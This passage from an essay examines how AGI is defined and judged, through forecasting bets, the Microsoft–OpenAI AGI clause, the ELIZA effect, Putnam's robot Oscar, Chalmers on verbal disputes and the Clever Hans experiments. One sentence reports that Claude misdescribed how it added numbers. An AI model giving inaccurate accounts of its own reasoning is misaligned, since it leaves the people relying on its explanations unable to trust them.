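Standards can also become too easy. Marcus, Quattrociocchi and Capraro say that some people have redefined AGI as broad success on benchmarks, "often in parallel with growing commercial and strategic incentives", and that others have replaced the cognitive definition with an economic one. The timing suggests that these incentives played a part but does not prove it. OpenAI published the economic definition in its 2018 charter, when it was a non-profit and had no products to sell.

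A later OpenAI definition of AGI was explicitly financial. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report that under the company's 2023 agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This standard was more concrete than "most economically valuable work", but Google's advertising system has earned more than $100 billion, and nobody thinks it has general intelligence.

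That example suggests checking that a loosened definition does not admit things everyone considers unintelligent, just as a stricter test should not exclude ordinary people. Huang's earlier definition, the billion-dollar app that R&D World reported, fails this check because a crude program could create such an app by luck if it made enough apps.

It is unclear how much people gain by claiming AGI. Roytburg (2026) writes in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that investors did not care about Huang's announcement in September. The belief that AGI is close may matter more to them than any single announcement. Marcus describes that belief as the premise of a trillion-dollar bet.

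Individual users lower their standards too, for reasons mostly unrelated to money. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, the simple chatbot that Jones and Bergen later used as a comparison. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. If a user wrote that she was unhappy, it might ask whether she thought coming here would help her not to be unhappy. People credited the program with understanding and motives. Weizenbaum wrote that very short exposure to it could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

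The ELIZA effect takes its name from reactions like these. In Hofstadter's example, a naive customer might think a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU" is grateful, although it is only displaying a stored message.

Knowing how a program works does not reliably prevent the effect. The sociologist Sherry Turkle noticed that many people avoided asking ELIZA questions that would confuse it, to maintain the illusion. Such a user gives the program a much easier test than a suspicious interrogator would, and she may be impressed by a conversation that she kept coherent herself.

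Some people confide in a program without mistaking it for a mind, just as people confide in a diary without thinking it understands them. Weizenbaum liked to tell how his secretary had been taken in by ELIZA. His daughter Miriam found the story arrogant. She thought the secretary needed an outlet for her feelings and that her father treated this need as stupidity.

The ELIZA effect is a good reason to give little weight to users' impressions of a chatbot, including those of executives who have used their own products for months. It does not explain results that don't depend on impressions. Software counted Astra's moves in the ARC games, so nobody's sympathy could have raised the score.

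### Bets, forecasts and a contract

One way to keep standards from drifting is to write them down and appoint a judge before the machine arrives. People have tried this with bets, forecasting questions and a commercial contract.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What counts as a yes |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus–Brundage bet (2024) | A panel that both men accept | AI can do 8 of 10 listed tasks by the end of 2027 |
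| Kurzweil–Kapor bet (2002) | Three human judges | A machine passes a long Turing test by 2029 |
| Metaculus question on "weakly general AI" (2020) | The staff of Metaculus, a forecasting site | One system passes four different tests |
| Forecasting Research Institute question | The institute's panel of experts | More than half agree that AGI, as the institute defines it, exists |
| Microsoft–OpenAI agreement (October 2025) | An independent expert panel | The panel verifies OpenAI's declaration of AGI |

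#### The ten tasks

If AI can do eight of the tasks in time, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. The list appears to run from easy to hard:

- Four tasks for ordinary adults: follow an unseen film, understand a new novel, write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts, and learn almost any new video game within hours.
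- Two for experts: write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases, and produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- Four for the most proficient humans: write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays, make Nobel-calibre discoveries, and translate published mathematical proofs into a form that software can check.

Brundage needs at least eight successes to win the bet. A system that did everything expected of ordinary adults and experts would score only six, so it would also have to complete at least two of the four hardest tasks. Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, but did not say that seven would be evidence against it. If Brundage loses, they could therefore still disagree about whether AGI exists.

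The judges have a good deal of discretion. They may consult anyone and take months to decide. They can count a task as done even if nobody has tried it, as long as it looks feasible with modest resources, which Marcus and Brundage suggest could be a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Ten completely separate systems would not qualify, though developers may do some tailoring for each task. After the ruling, the loser could still complain that the tailoring went too far or that the screenplays were not good enough for an Oscar.

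Marcus and Brundage have already had to revise the mathematics task. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, they limited it to proofs that rest on theorems already in libraries of formal mathematics, or that need only a little further reading to connect with them. They had not yet announced how much further reading they would allow. The system must succeed on 20 papers out of 20.

Marcus does not think AI has come close. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, he forecast in 2025 that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. Before Astra's release, he wrote in *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra* that even five out of ten would surprise him. In a September 2026 post, which gleem quotes in *On Progress Toward AGI*, he wrote that no AI had yet succeeded on any of the ten, as far as he knew.

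Marcus is one of the bettors, so his judgment does not settle the bet. The video-game task looks the most open to argument, since Astra learned the ARC games about as efficiently as people do, though those games are far simpler than most commercial ones. Marcus has better support on the mathematics task. Ernest Davis, who first framed that task, said in comments on Astra that the general problem did not seem close to being solved. Astra has since helped to formalize the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, but the bet requires 20 papers from different areas.

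Outside forecasters also favoured Marcus at first. An early copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gives him an 83% chance. Metaculus forecasters also gave AI a 99% chance of reading a novel and reliably answering questions about it before 2030, and a 90% chance of handling the proofs by then. They seem to have had less doubt about AI's prospects on those tasks than about Brundage's deadline and the requirement that AI complete eight tasks.

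#### A Turing test for money

In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, $20,000 that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Their rules are much stricter than those of Jones and Bergen. Each of three judges interviews the machine and three humans for two hours each. The machine must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four by how human they seem, and the machine must rank at least as high as two of the three humans.

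Jones and Bergen's five-minute games therefore do not decide the bet. Humans take exactly the same test as the machine, so it is hard to call the standard unfairly high. But with only three judges, luck could matter a good deal. Suppose, as an invented example, that a machine has a 30% chance of fooling each judge independently. Its chance of fooling at least two of the three is:

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

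It would pass that part of the test in about one session out of five, although it usually fails to fool any given judge. The ranking makes a lucky pass less likely. Even a convincing pass would settle only who wins the bet, because Kapor could still say, as Jones and Bergen do, that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems.

#### Four tests for one system

Metaculus wanted criteria that a typical college-educated person could easily meet. A system must pass a Turing test of the kind required for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest. It must score 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge and, working from images of the exam pages, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. It must also explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

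In February 2026, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relayed a claim by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that only the Atari game remained. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT, but the question requires one model to pass them all. The rule, which software designer Andy Matuschak reproduces in his notes, says the system must be "unified" enough to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, for example, and must not be a set of specialized parts "cobbled together". Metaculus's staff would have to decide how far a model may rely on separate tools before it stops being unified.

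The individual tests are also hard to apply. The Loebner contest last ran in 2019, and Metaculus's staff have had to work out from old transcripts what its silver medal required. GPT-3's success on the Winograd challenge is doubtful, because OpenAI's own paper reported a score of about 78% on WinoGrande, a larger and harder version.

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." The system has to identify what is too big. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer, so the designers hoped that a system would have to understand the sentence and could not rely on statistics from large collections of text. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* reports that statistics worked far better than anyone had expected, at least on the existing test set.

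The main weakness of fixing a test in advance is that the people who write it cannot use what they later learn from the machines that pass it. If Metaculus keeps the Winograd requirement, a system may meet it without having the understanding that the requirement was designed to detect. But forecasters who predicted an early date can complain if Metaculus changes the requirement after they made their predictions.

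#### A vote of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* avoids part of this problem by leaving the final judgement to people. It asks when more than half of its panel will agree that AGI exists. The definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that such a majority will form before 2100 and, if it does, expects it by 2050.

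No human could meet this definition, since no single person outperforms leading lawyers, accountants, programmers and translators at all of their jobs. The definition also depends on price, so a system that was too expensive to qualify could become AGI just because its owner cut the fee.

A majority vote would show what the panel thinks, but the answer would depend on who was voting. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), an earlier survey of the same panel, had 277 expert respondents: 63 computer scientists, 60 economists, 57 people from industry and 97 research staff from policy think tanks. If those 277 voted, a majority of 139 could declare that AGI had arrived even if every computer scientist disagreed. The panel's membership could also change completely before 2100.

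The wording of a question also matters. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey (2025)* criticizes another question about what the panel will decide, which offers a choice of slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030. The post objects that even the "slow" option describes something close to AGI. A panellist who expected much less would have no suitable answer, so a majority for "slow progress" could make the panel look more optimistic than it was. The AGI question at least states its definition, though panellists would still have to judge whether a system outperformed professionals in hundreds of occupations.

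#### The panel that was to verify AGI

The agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI involved by far the most money of all these arrangements. Under the terms Microsoft (2025) announced on 28 October, it kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI, and the two companies would share revenue until an independent panel verified that AGI had been reached. This gave OpenAI a reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it. Using an independent panel was a sensible way to handle that conflict.

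But the announcement did not say who would sit on the panel, who would choose them or what definition they would apply. The panel would act only after OpenAI had declared AGI, so no one could get a ruling from it on a system that OpenAI preferred not to call AGI. The members might also have disagreed, as experts like Agüera y Arcas and Walsh do.

In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. If the definition was still the profit figure reported from the 2023 agreement, the panel would have needed expertise in accounting more than in intelligence.

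The arrangement lasted six months. On 27 April 2026 the companies announced that OpenAI would go on paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The payments had previously depended on a verdict about AGI. Microsoft's licence would run to 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Willison inferred from the announcement's wording that the AGI clause was gone, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same, and Brockman later confirmed it. OpenAI had made no public declaration of AGI for the panel to verify.

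## Is the question one of discovery or of decision?

Suppose a panel of experts knew everything about an AI system, including every task it could do, how it learned and how it produced its answers. If they still disagreed about whether it was intelligent, more research would not help them, and they would have to decide how to use the word. This would be a problem for the panel that Microsoft and OpenAI wanted to verify AGI, since the companies treated AGI as a fact that experts could check.

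### Turing's prediction about words

Turing dismissed the question "Can machines think?" but predicted that by the end of the century one would be able to "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted." He expected both educated opinion and the use of words to change.

This was a bold forecast in 1950. *Can Machines Think*, an early reply in the journal *Philosophy*, objected that if a machine announced that it had toothache, people would not take the words as they would from a human, and might suppose there was a gramophone record inside. It describes private experience as something "we refuse to attribute to machines", and the word "refuse" suggests a decision more than a discovery.

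Turing's forecast that by 2000 people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted did not come true. When Drew McDermott said in 1997 that Deep Blue thought about chess, he was arguing with people who denied it.

The public now seems more willing to talk this way. In YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump*, 33% of Americans said AI can think better than the average person, 25% said about the same and 29% said worse. They rated AI level with the average college professor and far above the average toddler.

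The survey question is worded as if AI thinks, so these figures don't show that most Americans believe machines think. Someone can agree that a calculator remembers numbers better than he does without believing that calculators have memories. People may also have had different machines in mind. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 29% of US adults named chatbots as the technology they first think of when they hear "AI", and 8% named robots or science fiction.

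Turing thought it absurd to answer the question "Can machines think?" with a poll. The use of a word can change without anyone learning anything new about what it describes. In his 1950 paper, Turing explained digital computers by comparing them with a "human computer", a person who calculates by following fixed rules. Today "computer" nearly always means a machine, but that change did not come from a discovery about the people who did the calculations.

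Turing may have wanted to change the word's meaning as well as predict how it would change. Miłkowski (2022) argues in *Turing's Conceptual Engineering* that Turing was redesigning the concept of intelligence. One reviewer of a draft found this very plausible but asked what purposes the new concept was supposed to serve, and another asked what was wrong with the old one. Both are good questions for anyone who proposes a new use for an old word, including the executives who announced AGI in September.

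### Putnam's robot

Hilary Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, gave the classic argument that a question about machine minds can call for a decision, though he wrote about consciousness rather than intelligence. He imagined a robot called Oscar who is "psychologically isomorphic" to a human, meaning that the same psychological laws describe them both. Oscar need not behave exactly like any particular person, since the same laws can describe two people who act differently. He also need not have anything like a brain. When he looks at something red and says that it looks red, an electronic switch might turn on where a human's neurons would fire.

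Putnam first rejected three arguments that Oscar cannot be conscious:

- Oscar only plays back his programmer's wit, as a record plays music. Putnam replied that Oscar can learn. If he grows up among humans and one day makes up a joke, the programmer invented a system that can produce jokes, but not that joke.
- Oscar has no character of his own, because someone could reprogram him. Putnam replied that a surgeon might one day turn a criminal into a good citizen, and that Oscar can be reprogrammed only as far as a human can.
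- Oscar's states are merely physical and ours are not. Putnam replied that this assumes what it is supposed to prove.

He added that the usual arguments against Oscar being conscious rely on Oscar being a designed, predictable artifact. If people discovered that superintelligent creators had designed them too, the same arguments would imply that people had never been conscious.

The arguments in Oscar's favour were no better. Some materialists held that a sensation is a brain process. Suppose seeing red occurs with physical state P1 in humans and with a different state, P2, in Oscar. Oscar lacks the sensation if it is P1, but has it if it is "P1 or P2". Putnam complained that nobody had explained how to choose between these.

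Other philosophers thought that words like "angry" get their whole meaning from a theory of how people behave. The robot Oscar fits any such theory as well as a human does, so the words would apply to him too. Putnam objected that theories can turn out to be false, so if "pain" got its whole meaning from one, a man in severe pain would have to allow that pain might not exist.

Putnam took more interest in an argument that Paul Ziff had made in conversation. Ziff held that only living things can be conscious, and that structure, not behaviour, determines what is alive. If a gardener takes apart an unusual flower and finds gears and tiny furnaces, she will call it a clever mechanism instead of a plant. By this argument, Oscar is also a mechanism, so he is not alive and cannot be conscious.

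Putnam replied that structure matters so much for plants because they do little. For something that acts like a person, behaviour and its organization count for more. He also imagined two artifacts with the same psychology, one made of soft, protoplasm-like material and the other of hardware. Ziff's rule could count the soft one as conscious and the hard one as not, which Putnam thought conflicted with what many English speakers mean by "alive." Finally, people can imagine a robot in love, absurdly or not, but they cannot imagine a married bachelor, so "Oscar is alive" may be false but is not a contradiction.

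That left the view that Oscar either is or is not conscious and nobody can ever know which. To answer it, Putnam imagined that the robots build robots of their own, which he called ROBOTS:

1. The robots know everything about how the ROBOTS work, both physically and psychologically.
2. A robot philosopher can still ask whether ROBOTS are conscious. The question is grammatical, and he can picture either answer.
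3. Humans looking on would see no reason to think that he was missing a hidden fact.
4. Humans stand to robots as the robots stand to ROBOTS.
5. So humans have no reason to think that they are missing a hidden fact about Oscar.

Putnam concluded that the question of whether robots are conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". People have to decide whether to treat robots as fellow members of their linguistic community. Until they do, "Oscar is conscious", said of a robot named Oscar, is neither true nor false. Putnam preferred to include robots because he thought discriminating against them for having hard bodies was as silly as discriminating against people for their skin colour.

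The fourth step is the weak one. Someone who thinks that humans have real sensations, and that robots only have states that do the same job, can agree that the robot philosopher is missing nothing, because he thinks neither the robots nor the ROBOTS feel anything. He can still think that humans have something Oscar may lack. The story shows that a question can be grammatical and easy to picture without having an answer, but it does not show that the question about Oscar has no answer.

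Rogers Albritton, who commented on Putnam in the same issue of the *Journal of Philosophy*, thought him "too ready to give robots the vote." Albritton quoted Wittgenstein's remark that his attitude towards another human being is an attitude towards a soul, and not an opinion that the person has one. Albritton thought something like this was right, and to that extent agreed with Putnam about other people's minds. But he doubted some of Putnam's assumptions about humans, including that everything in human psychology has a physical counterpart.

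Albritton also granted that people who met such a talkative robot might "helplessly" accept it as one of them. Putnam's word "decision" fits this poorly, since people who credited ELIZA with understanding did so without deliberating. If the same thing happened on a larger scale, machines could join the linguistic community without anyone deciding to admit them.

### From Oscar to language models

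Oscar's intelligence is much less of a problem than his consciousness. By stipulation, he has the same psychology as a human, so he can learn a trade, plan a trip and find his way home without a map. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many environments, Oscar has it and nothing is left to decide. A question would remain only for someone who thinks, like Searle, that a machine could do all this without understanding anything, and it would be close to Putnam's question about consciousness.

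Language models are a harder case because their psychology doesn't match ours, as the gap between GPT-5's mathematics and its memory showed. Putnam could assume that he knew everything about Oscar's abilities, but researchers still have to discover what Astra can do and how. Even then, people will have to decide how much of the human combination of abilities a system needs to count as intelligent. Putnam mentioned the mechanical mice that Claude Shannon built as a model of how animals learn by conditioning. The mice have a psychology in Putnam's broad sense, though nobody thinks they are conscious. Astra falls somewhere between the mice and Oscar, and Putnam's argument doesn't help with cases in between.

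People can accept some of what a machine says without accepting the rest, so membership of the linguistic community need not be the single decision that Putnam also treated it as. The National Humanities Center's *Challenges for a Humanoid Robot* (2011) uses the example of C-3PO, the robot from *Star Wars*. If his reports about where he is and what he is about to do keep turning out to be right, people would be much worse off ignoring them, so they would act on his words as they would on a person's. They could still not take his word when he says he is in pain.

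According to Putnam, people accept what others say about their own minds unless they have a special reason for distrust. Researchers have such a reason with Claude, which misdescribed how it added numbers. They can still trust its answer to a sum without trusting its explanation.

### Banning the word

David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, offers a way to find out how much of a disagreement is about facts. He starts with a case from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does in the sense that he passes to the north, east, south and west of it, but not in the sense of passing from its front to its side to its back. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel went, so once they separate the two senses, they have nothing left to argue about.

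Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. To test for this:

1. Ban the disputed word, along with its synonyms.
2. Look for a claim in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about and that was part of the original dispute.
3. If there is such a claim, the dispute was at least partly about something else. If there is none, it was probably verbal.

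Two people who disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer can stop using that word and still disagree about whether he held the knife. Astronomers who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet already agree about its size and orbit, so without the word "planet" they would have much less to argue about.

"This system is intelligent" falls between these cases. Two people who agree not to use the words "intelligent", "smart" and "AGI" may still disagree about how reliable the system is, whether it keeps learning after training, how it works and what status people should give it. The claims in the table are invented examples.

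| What remains | A claim that avoids the word | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | It will handle 99 out of 100 unusual insurance claims correctly | A trial with new claims |
| Learning after training | It will make fewer mistakes in its tenth week in a job than in its first | Ten weeks in the job |
| Mechanism | It adds by a method that works for any two numbers | Longer sums, and a look inside the network |
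| Status | A hospital should let it change a patient's dose without asking a doctor | Its error rate, and agreement on what risk is acceptable |

The first three are matters of discovery. The last also depends on evidence, but two doctors could agree on the error rate and still disagree about whether it was low enough.

The method distinguishes some disputes over existing systems from others. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus deny that models cope reliably with unfamiliar situations. They can state that claim without the word "intelligence", and an experiment could prove it wrong. Another dispute is over whether a system that cannot store memories can have general intelligence. Both sides agree that the system lacks this ability, so it is hard to say what they disagree about without using the disputed word.

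Chalmers also suggests splitting a disputed word into separate terms, one for each meaning. The makers of Clerk, the invented office worker, could say that it has intelligence₁, the ability to outperform people at most paid work, while the makers of Novice could claim intelligence₂, the ability to learn unfamiliar things as quickly as a person. If each company agreed that its rival's product had the other kind, they could disagree only about which product to advertise simply as "intelligent".

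Some words may be an exception because they are so basic that no simpler ones can express the disagreement. Chalmers's examples include "ought" and "conscious". Two people might agree about everything a mouse does and how its brain works but disagree about whether it has experiences. They could not restate their disagreement without using "experience" or a similar word, yet Chalmers thinks it would be hasty to call it verbal. Putnam, by contrast, thought that in Oscar's case there was nothing left to be right or wrong about.

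"Intelligent" does not seem to be a word of this kind, because people can usually explain what they mean by it in terms of goals, tasks or learning. If someone accepts every fact about what Astra can do and how it learns and works, but denies that it is *really* intelligent, they should be able to say what is missing. If they answer that Astra has no experiences, the dispute is now about consciousness. If they cannot name anything, they are probably defending a particular way of using the word.

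### Why people argue over a word

Chalmers thinks some disputes about words are worth having. People may have to settle what a word means to find out whether someone has broken a law or kept a contract. Under Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, a verdict that a system was "AGI" would have affected payments and rights to technology, so the companies could not have simply stopped using the word.

People also argue about what a word should mean. *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2023) defines a metalinguistic negotiation as a dispute in which speakers appear to use a word in conflicting ways, and by doing so express views about how people should use it. For example, two sports fans may agree about how fast a racehorse runs and how hard it trains, but argue about whether it is an athlete. One of them thinks the word should cover animals, perhaps because he wants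 the horse to be eligible for an athlete-of-the-year award.

A dictionary would not settle this dispute. The fans could look up "athlete", find that it covers only humans, and go on arguing about whether it should. Plunkett and Sundell distinguish this kind of dispute from a descriptive one, in which people disagree about how speakers use a word.

Some negotiations over a word's meaning are about where to set a threshold, and others are about what to measure. Two colleagues who say "It's cold in here" and "No, it isn't" may both have read the thermometer and be arguing about the threshold for calling an office cold. Arguments about AGI include both kinds. Brockman's guess about which model would cross most people's line concerns the threshold, while Rebecca Johnson's objection to OpenAI's economic definition concerns what to measure.

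Plunkett and Sundell are cautious about calling any particular dispute a negotiation, and it would be a mistake to treat the whole September argument as one. When Toby Walsh bet his hat that Astra would fail at something a child can do, he was making a claim about Astra, and changing the meaning of "AGI" would not affect whether he was right.

People negotiating over how to use the word "intelligent" can have a real disagreement even though each means something different by it. Calling a system intelligent may encourage a manager to give it work that nobody has tested it on, while refusing to do so may encourage a regulator to ignore what it can do. If the word has these effects, people have reason to care who uses it and for what.

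Some choices of meaning are also better than others. A definition of AGI that covered both Clerk and Novice would serve an employer poorly, because he needs to know which of them can do the accounts. Plunkett and Sundell point out that a speaker may apply different standards in different settings. He might want a word to follow real divisions in nature when he is in a laboratory, and to serve a practical purpose in everyday life.

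### Could intelligence be like water?

A realist will object that the division already exists in nature. People used the word "water" for thousands of years before chemists discovered that water was H₂O. A clear, drinkable liquid made of something else would not be water, even if everyone who tasted it said that it was. Putnam himself made this kind of argument famous in the 1970s. Perhaps intelligence is also a natural kind, a category that exists whether or not people have understood it. Humans would be the known samples. Once scientists had found out what makes humans intelligent, they could look for the same thing in Astra, and nobody would have to decide whether to count it as intelligent.

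This objection explains how people can use a word competently for centuries and still be wrong about what it applies to. But the objection works for water because nearly all the samples shared an underlying structure that explained why they behaved alike. Chemists found, by contrast, that people had used the name jade for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Jewellers went on calling both of them jade, and they could have reserved the name for one without making any mistake in chemistry.

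It is not yet clear which of these cases intelligence resembles. AI abilities tend to rise together, which may or may not point to a single underlying capacity. GPT-5's uneven scores show that a machine can be strong in one ability and weak in another, and Claude's method of adding shows that a single ability can work in more than one way. If "intelligence" named the particular mechanism that humans use, a machine could solve every problem a human can and still lack intelligence. Realists would then have discovered something important about humans, but they would not have given much reason to reserve the word for humans.

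If intelligence is a natural kind, it could also turn out to be broader than the human examples suggest. Flight, which Hofstadter and McDermott both used as a comparison, turned out not to require flapping, because the wings of birds and aeroplanes both produce lift. If research showed that intelligence likewise doesn't require some feature of human thinking, that could support the claim that a machine is intelligent.

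Chalmers advises realists to spend less effort asking what something "really is", and instead to state what they want it to explain and then find out what does explain that. In his example from *Moby-Dick*, the narrator knows that whales have lungs and warm blood but still calls them fish. A biologist who wants to explain how whales breathe has good reason to group them with mammals, but the narrator is not mistaken about the animal.

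People use the idea of intelligence partly to explain why some creatures and machines can cope with problems they have never met before. If researchers found a single mechanism behind this ability in humans, crows and some computers, most people would probably be happy to call it intelligence, and researchers could then check whether Astra had it. If they found several mechanisms, people would have to decide whether to use one word for all of them, as jewellers did with jade.

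## Which earlier disputes about minds were settled, and what settled them?

Dissections settled whether apes lack a part of the human brain, and experiments settled whether a horse could do arithmetic. Doctors came to treat newborn babies as able to feel pain, and British legislators did the same for crabs, lobsters and octopuses. In both cases, scientists were still arguing about part of the question.

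### A horse that did fractions

In the summer of 1904, visitors to a Berlin courtyard could watch a horse named Hans seem to add fractions. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was a former mathematics teacher who had spent four years teaching him. Hans answered by tapping his right forefoot. Asked for 2/5 plus 1/2, he tapped nine times and then ten. For the factors of 28, he tapped 2, 4, 7, 14 and 28. He also seemed to tell the time, spell words with a table of numbered letters and pick out the note that spoiled a chord, according to *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911), a book by the psychologist who eventually explained the performance. Experienced teachers put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14.

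Fraud seemed unlikely. Von Osten charged no fee, and he taught Hans much as a primary school teacher would, with wooden pins, a counting frame and rewards of bread and carrots. Hans also answered other people when his owner was away. A zoologist named Schillings arrived in July as a sceptic, got correct answers himself and began bringing new guests daily. Other naturalists said they were convinced, and some took Hans as evidence that human and animal minds are essentially alike.

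Some doubters thought Hans had a huge memory but no understanding. Others suspected secret signals but disagreed about whether they came from von Osten's slouch hat, his long coat, his eyes, or the hand he put into a pocket full of carrots. The hat was an unlikely source, since Hans also answered Schillings, who usually worked bareheaded or in a cap.

Thirteen men met on 11 and 12 September to investigate the charge of trickery. They included a circus manager, the director of the zoo and Carl Stumpf, who directed the Psychological Institute in Berlin. Different members watched different parts of von Osten's body, while the circus manager watched the whole man. They found no tricks and said they had also ruled out unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar". They called for a serious investigation. The commission had not tried to determine whether Hans could think, but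 many people took its findings to mean that he could.

The commission had come close to the right experiment. Schillings asked Hans to tap a number and then left. Von Osten, who had been indoors and didn't know the number, came out and told Hans to do a calculation with it. In five attempts, Hans nearly always tapped the original number instead of the result. The members thought Schillings might have confused the horse by twice telling him to repeat the number for von Osten. In their published statement, they mentioned having von Osten ask questions he couldn't answer himself, but not how badly Hans had done.

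Stumpf then began a longer investigation with two colleagues, Oskar Pfungst and Erich von Hornbostel. They worked with Hans about four times a week from 13 October to 29 November. Pfungst ran some trials of each task with a questioner who knew the answer and others in which nobody present knew it. To test addition, for example, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum.

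| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when nobody knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Read a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Find a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Add two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Count balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

In one trial, only Hans could see a card with an 8 on it, and he tapped 14 times. When von Osten knew the number too, Hans tapped 8.

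Hans clearly needed help from someone who knew the answer. To find out how the help reached him, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials when he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 trials when he could not. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort from them could not explain the difference. In another 11 trials, nobody could tell whether he had seen the questioner, because he strained so hard to look.

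Pfungst discovered the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten bent his head and body slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. At the right number, von Osten's head jerked slightly upwards, and Hans stopped. Von Osten did not know he was doing this. Schillings and, at first, Pfungst also made similar movements without knowing it. Once Pfungst had learned to control his movements, he could get any answer by moving on purpose, without asking a question. He could also get the right answer by thinking hard about a number, because his head then moved whether he wanted it to or not.

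Over years of earning carrots for correct answers, Hans had learned to notice movements so small that a circus manager looking for tricks missed them. He had not learned to count. Before the experiments, Stumpf had suspected some kind of faint whisper, because he did not believe a horse could see what the circus manager couldn't.

Stumpf published the explanation on 9 December 1904, less than three months after the commission's statement, and Pfungst's full account appeared in German in 1907. Von Osten never accepted it. When Hans first failed with the blinders on, he was furious with the horse, but by the next day he believed in its intelligence as firmly as ever. He later forbade further experiments and went on showing Hans to visitors. Many of them knew what movements to look for and still reported that there were none.

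The mistake did little harm outside Berlin, but it took up four years of von Osten's life and led to accusations of fraud against him and Schillings, which Stumpf thought unjust. The trials showed that Hans couldn't count, but not whether another horse could learn to. Stumpf nevertheless argued that horses must be incapable of conceptual thought, because such patient teaching had produced no trace of it. But Hans could earn his carrots by watching people's heads, so he had no need to learn arithmetic.

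### A ridge in the brain

In 1857 Richard Owen, one of Britain's leading anatomists, told the Linnean Society that three features of the brain are unique to humans: a lobe at the back, a hollow that runs into this lobe, and a small ridge in the hollow called the hippocampus minor. (This is not the hippocampus that neuroscientists now associate with memory.) Owen used these features to place humans in their own subclass of mammals. His claim mattered more after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, because a sharp break between human and ape brains would have made it harder to believe that humans and apes share an ancestor.

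Owen had some evidence. A German anatomist, Friedrich Tiedemann, had written in 1825 that apes have no hippocampus minor. Owen could also point to a published drawing of a chimpanzee's brain in which the back of the upper brain, unlike in humans, did not cover the cerebellum. But Schroeder van der Kolk and Vrolik, the two Dutch anatomists who published the drawing, had worked from a brain that had sagged out of shape, as a French anatomist had already pointed out.

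Thomas Henry Huxley, a younger anatomist and an ally of Darwin, explained in *On the Relations of Man to the Lower Animals* (1863) that anyone with a monkey's skull could check Owen's claim about the lobe. The brain fills the skull, so a plaster cast of the skull's interior preserves the shape the brain had in life. Casts from apes and nearly all monkeys show the upper brain extending back over the cerebellum. Huxley compared Owen's error to thinking that the lungs fill only a small part of the chest because they shrink when someone opens the chest.

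The hollow and the ridge lie inside the brain, so anatomists had to dissect it to find them. Huxley flatly contradicted Owen at a public meeting in Oxford in 1860 and published his evidence the following January. Others soon reported on the brains of an orang-utan, a chimpanzee and many kinds of monkey. The geologist Charles Lyell wrote in 1863 that anatomists in England alone had examined fifteen genera of primates in under five years, and that the London Zoological Gardens had supplied almost all the animals.

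Some of the most convincing evidence came from Schroeder van der Kolk and Vrolik, who disliked Huxley's views and opposed the idea that species develop from one another. But they objected to Owen's use of their drawing. They dissected an orang-utan, admitted that the drawing was wrong, and showed the disputed parts to the Academy of Amsterdam. All the anatomists present agreed that the parts were there, although some doubt remained about the hippocampus minor, which had been clearer when the brain was fresh.

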